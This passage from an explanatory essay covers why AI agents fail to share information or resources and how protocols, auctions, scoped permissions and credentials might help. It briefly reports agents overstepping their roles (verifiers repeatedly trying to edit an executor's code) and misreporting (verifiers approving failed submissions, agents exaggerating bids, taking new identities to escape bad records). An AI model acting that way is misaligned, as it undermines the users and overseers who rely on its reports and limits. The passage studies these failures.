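Whatever the incentives, an agent may withhold what others need because it doesn't know they need it. Requiring agents to read their messages before placing an order helped in Paliskara and colleagues' experiment, but agents don't necessarily use the information they receive.

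*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) split software tasks among three agents. A planner read the full requirements, an executor changed the code, and a verifier approved or rejected the result. The planner's messages contained 79 percent of the critical details on average, but only 24 percent appeared in the executor's commands and their results. The executor may have understood some details without repeating them, so the real loss is probably smaller. The verifiers approved 49 percent of the submissions that failed automatic tests.

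Telling agents more can also make an exchange less fair. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) compared how pairs of agents divided gains when they had different amounts of information. Full disclosure increased both agents' gains with Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3. With GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, it increased the gains of the agent better placed to extract them but reduced the other agent's gains by a larger amount. A designer could limit this risk by having agents reveal only what a decision requires.

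### What agent protocols make possible

Agents from different companies also need a common way to exchange what they have. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to outside software. A program called a server can offer the agent tools to run, resources such as files to read, and ready-made prompts. For example, a server might give Nadia's agent the cluster's dashboard and a command to postpone her jobs.

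With the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, an agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents can then send it tasks, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards. Agents exchange messages about a task and return finished results, called artifacts. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, they don't have to reveal their plans, internal thoughts or tools.

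Agent cards address the problem of not knowing whom to ask, which seemed to hold back agents in the network of 100,000 software tools. But a card describes what an agent can do, not everything it knows, so nobody would learn from it that Rosa's job can wait until Friday.

An agent can follow a protocol such as A2A perfectly and still decline every request, because the protocol makes sharing possible but doesn't make the agent willing to share. In Yadav and colleagues' company, a working message system and a directory weren't enough to get the o3 agents to share.

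### Using prices to set priorities

Even willing, well-informed agents need to know whose work comes first. A lead that ranks jobs by value can decide this for a small team, but Paliskara and colleagues found that it didn't solve the problem in their largest teams. Spending limits can prevent accidents like one mentioned in *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), in which a student used up an entire course's token budget. But like the quotas discussed earlier, they don't decide whose work comes first.

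An auction lets agents show how much they need something. Suppose three agents want the same hour on the cluster for their users, Nadia, Viktor and Omar. The hour is worth 9 credits to Nadia, 6 to Viktor and 2 to Omar. Each agent submits a secret bid, and the highest bidder gets the hour but pays the second-highest bid. If all three agents bid what the hour is worth to their users, Nadia gets it for 6 credits, 3 less than it is worth to her.

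No agent gains by bidding anything other than what the hour is worth to it. If Nadia's agent bids 7, it still wins and still pays 6. If it bids 5, it loses an hour worth 9 that it could have had for 6. Viktor's agent could win by bidding 10, but it would then pay 9 for something worth 6. An auction also protects privacy, because Rosa's agent can bid nothing tonight and save her credits for Friday without explaining why her job can wait.

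Tomašev and colleagues propose auctions for computing power, data and queue priority. Every user would start with the same amount of a special currency for their agent to spend. The proposal draws on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's "envy test", under which an allocation is fair if nobody would prefer someone else's share, including any unspent money.

The example passes this test if each user starts with 10 credits. Nadia ends with the hour and 4 credits. Viktor values that combination at 6 + 4 = 10, the same as the 10 credits he still has. Omar values it at only 6, so he prefers to keep his 10 credits. Nadia values it at 13, so she wouldn't swap either.

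Unequal budgets change the result. If Nadia has only 5 credits and Viktor has 20, Viktor wins and pays 5. The hour then goes to a use worth 6 instead of 9, and Nadia would prefer Viktor's outcome to her own.

Equal credits don't make agents equally good at bidding. If Nadia's agent wrongly values the hour at 5 for her, she loses it despite having enough credits. Tomašev and colleagues raise this objection themselves and cite evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. The second-price rule makes a single auction simple, but agents that carry credits over between nights must also judge when to save and when to spend, which gives more capable agents another advantage.

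The proposal also leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one to bid for them. A bid measures what a user will give up for something, which isn't always the right basis for deciding who gets it. A clinic, for example, shouldn't make an urgent patient outbid someone who wants a routine check.

Agents could also compensate one another directly. In one of Tomašev and colleagues' examples, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation, and one gives way in return for credits that it can spend on something its user cares about more. Such payments can tempt agents to exaggerate how much their users want something. If Nadia's 6 credits were split equally among the losing bidders, Viktor's agent could raise his share from 3 to 4 by bidding 8 instead of 6, but it might then win the hour and have to pay more than the hour is worth to him.

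### Limiting the damage from misplaced trust

An agent can share access with another agent it distrusts if it limits what the other can do. It can give a permission a narrow scope, meaning that it covers few actions, and make it expire after a set time. If the access key in the earlier example allowed only 500 of spending and expired in the morning, the expected loss from sharing it with one agent would fall from 10 to 0.5. Posting it where 100 agents could see it would still be unwise, because the expected loss of about 48 would exceed the 20 saved.

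Under the July 2026 rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a server should state which permissions, or scopes, a request needs. Since the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (2025), an agent has also been able to ask for more permissions as its work requires them. Rosa's agent could start with permission to read the schedule and ask for permission to cancel a job only when it needed to. For long jobs, the Agentic AI Foundation also points to refresh tokens, which let an agent renew its access without asking the user to log in again. These tokens reduce interruptions, but they also let an agent keep working long after its user has stopped paying attention. Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol, so using the protocol doesn't guarantee any of these protections.

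Software limits keep agents to their roles better than instructions do. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times when only a prompt defined their role, and 72 times when the system restricted their access. The teams completed about as many tasks either way. As a side effect of the restrictions, executors did more of the planning themselves.

Limited permissions reduce the damage a bad partner can do, but they don't help an agent choose a good one. To choose well, an agent needs to know who a potential partner is and how it has behaved. A2A's first stable version, released in March 2026, added signed agent cards, which make it harder to forge another agent's card. But a signature doesn't show that the agent will behave as its card describes.

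Tomašev and colleagues suggest adding permanent digital identities and signed statements called verifiable credentials. The cluster's owner could sign a statement that Viktor's agent had returned unused tokens on 40 nights, and the agent could show it to another cluster's owner. The second owner could check the signature without contacting the first, but would still have to trust the first owner's judgment. A record should also name the model the agent runs on, since a new model may behave differently under the same identity.

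Agents might escape a bad record by taking on a new identity. One user could also register ten agents and collect 100 credits instead of 10. Tomašev and colleagues propose requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person, for example through an iris scan or confirmation by people already in the system. This would make auctions fairer, but users would have to submit to a scan or reveal who they know.

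### Matching remedies to causes

| Why agents withhold | Remedy | Evidence | Known side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Bonuses, explicit steps or an instruction to help the group | Bonuses and steps raised most models' output in Yadav and colleagues' company | A selfish agent can exploit a generous group |
| Private cost | Contracts or mediators | Average scores of 80 and 70, against 7 without them, in Tewolde and colleagues' games | Agents shirk where a contract doesn't apply and write limits that are too strict |
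| Missing information | Reading messages before acting, or fuller disclosure | Reading first raised Opus 5's success from 46 to 73 percent in Paliskara and colleagues' reruns | With some models, full disclosure helps the better-placed agent at the other's expense |
| Unclear priority | A stated order, a lead or an auction | A stated order raised Opus 5's score from 65 to 97 in Paliskara and colleagues' hardest code release; the auction is still a proposal | A lead can use up scarce time, and an auction favors larger budgets and abler bidders |
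| Distrust | Limited permissions, verified identities and short records | Enforced limits cut attempts to edit another agent's code from 256 to 72 in Kim and colleagues' tests | Executors did more of the planning themselves, and longer records reduced cooperation |
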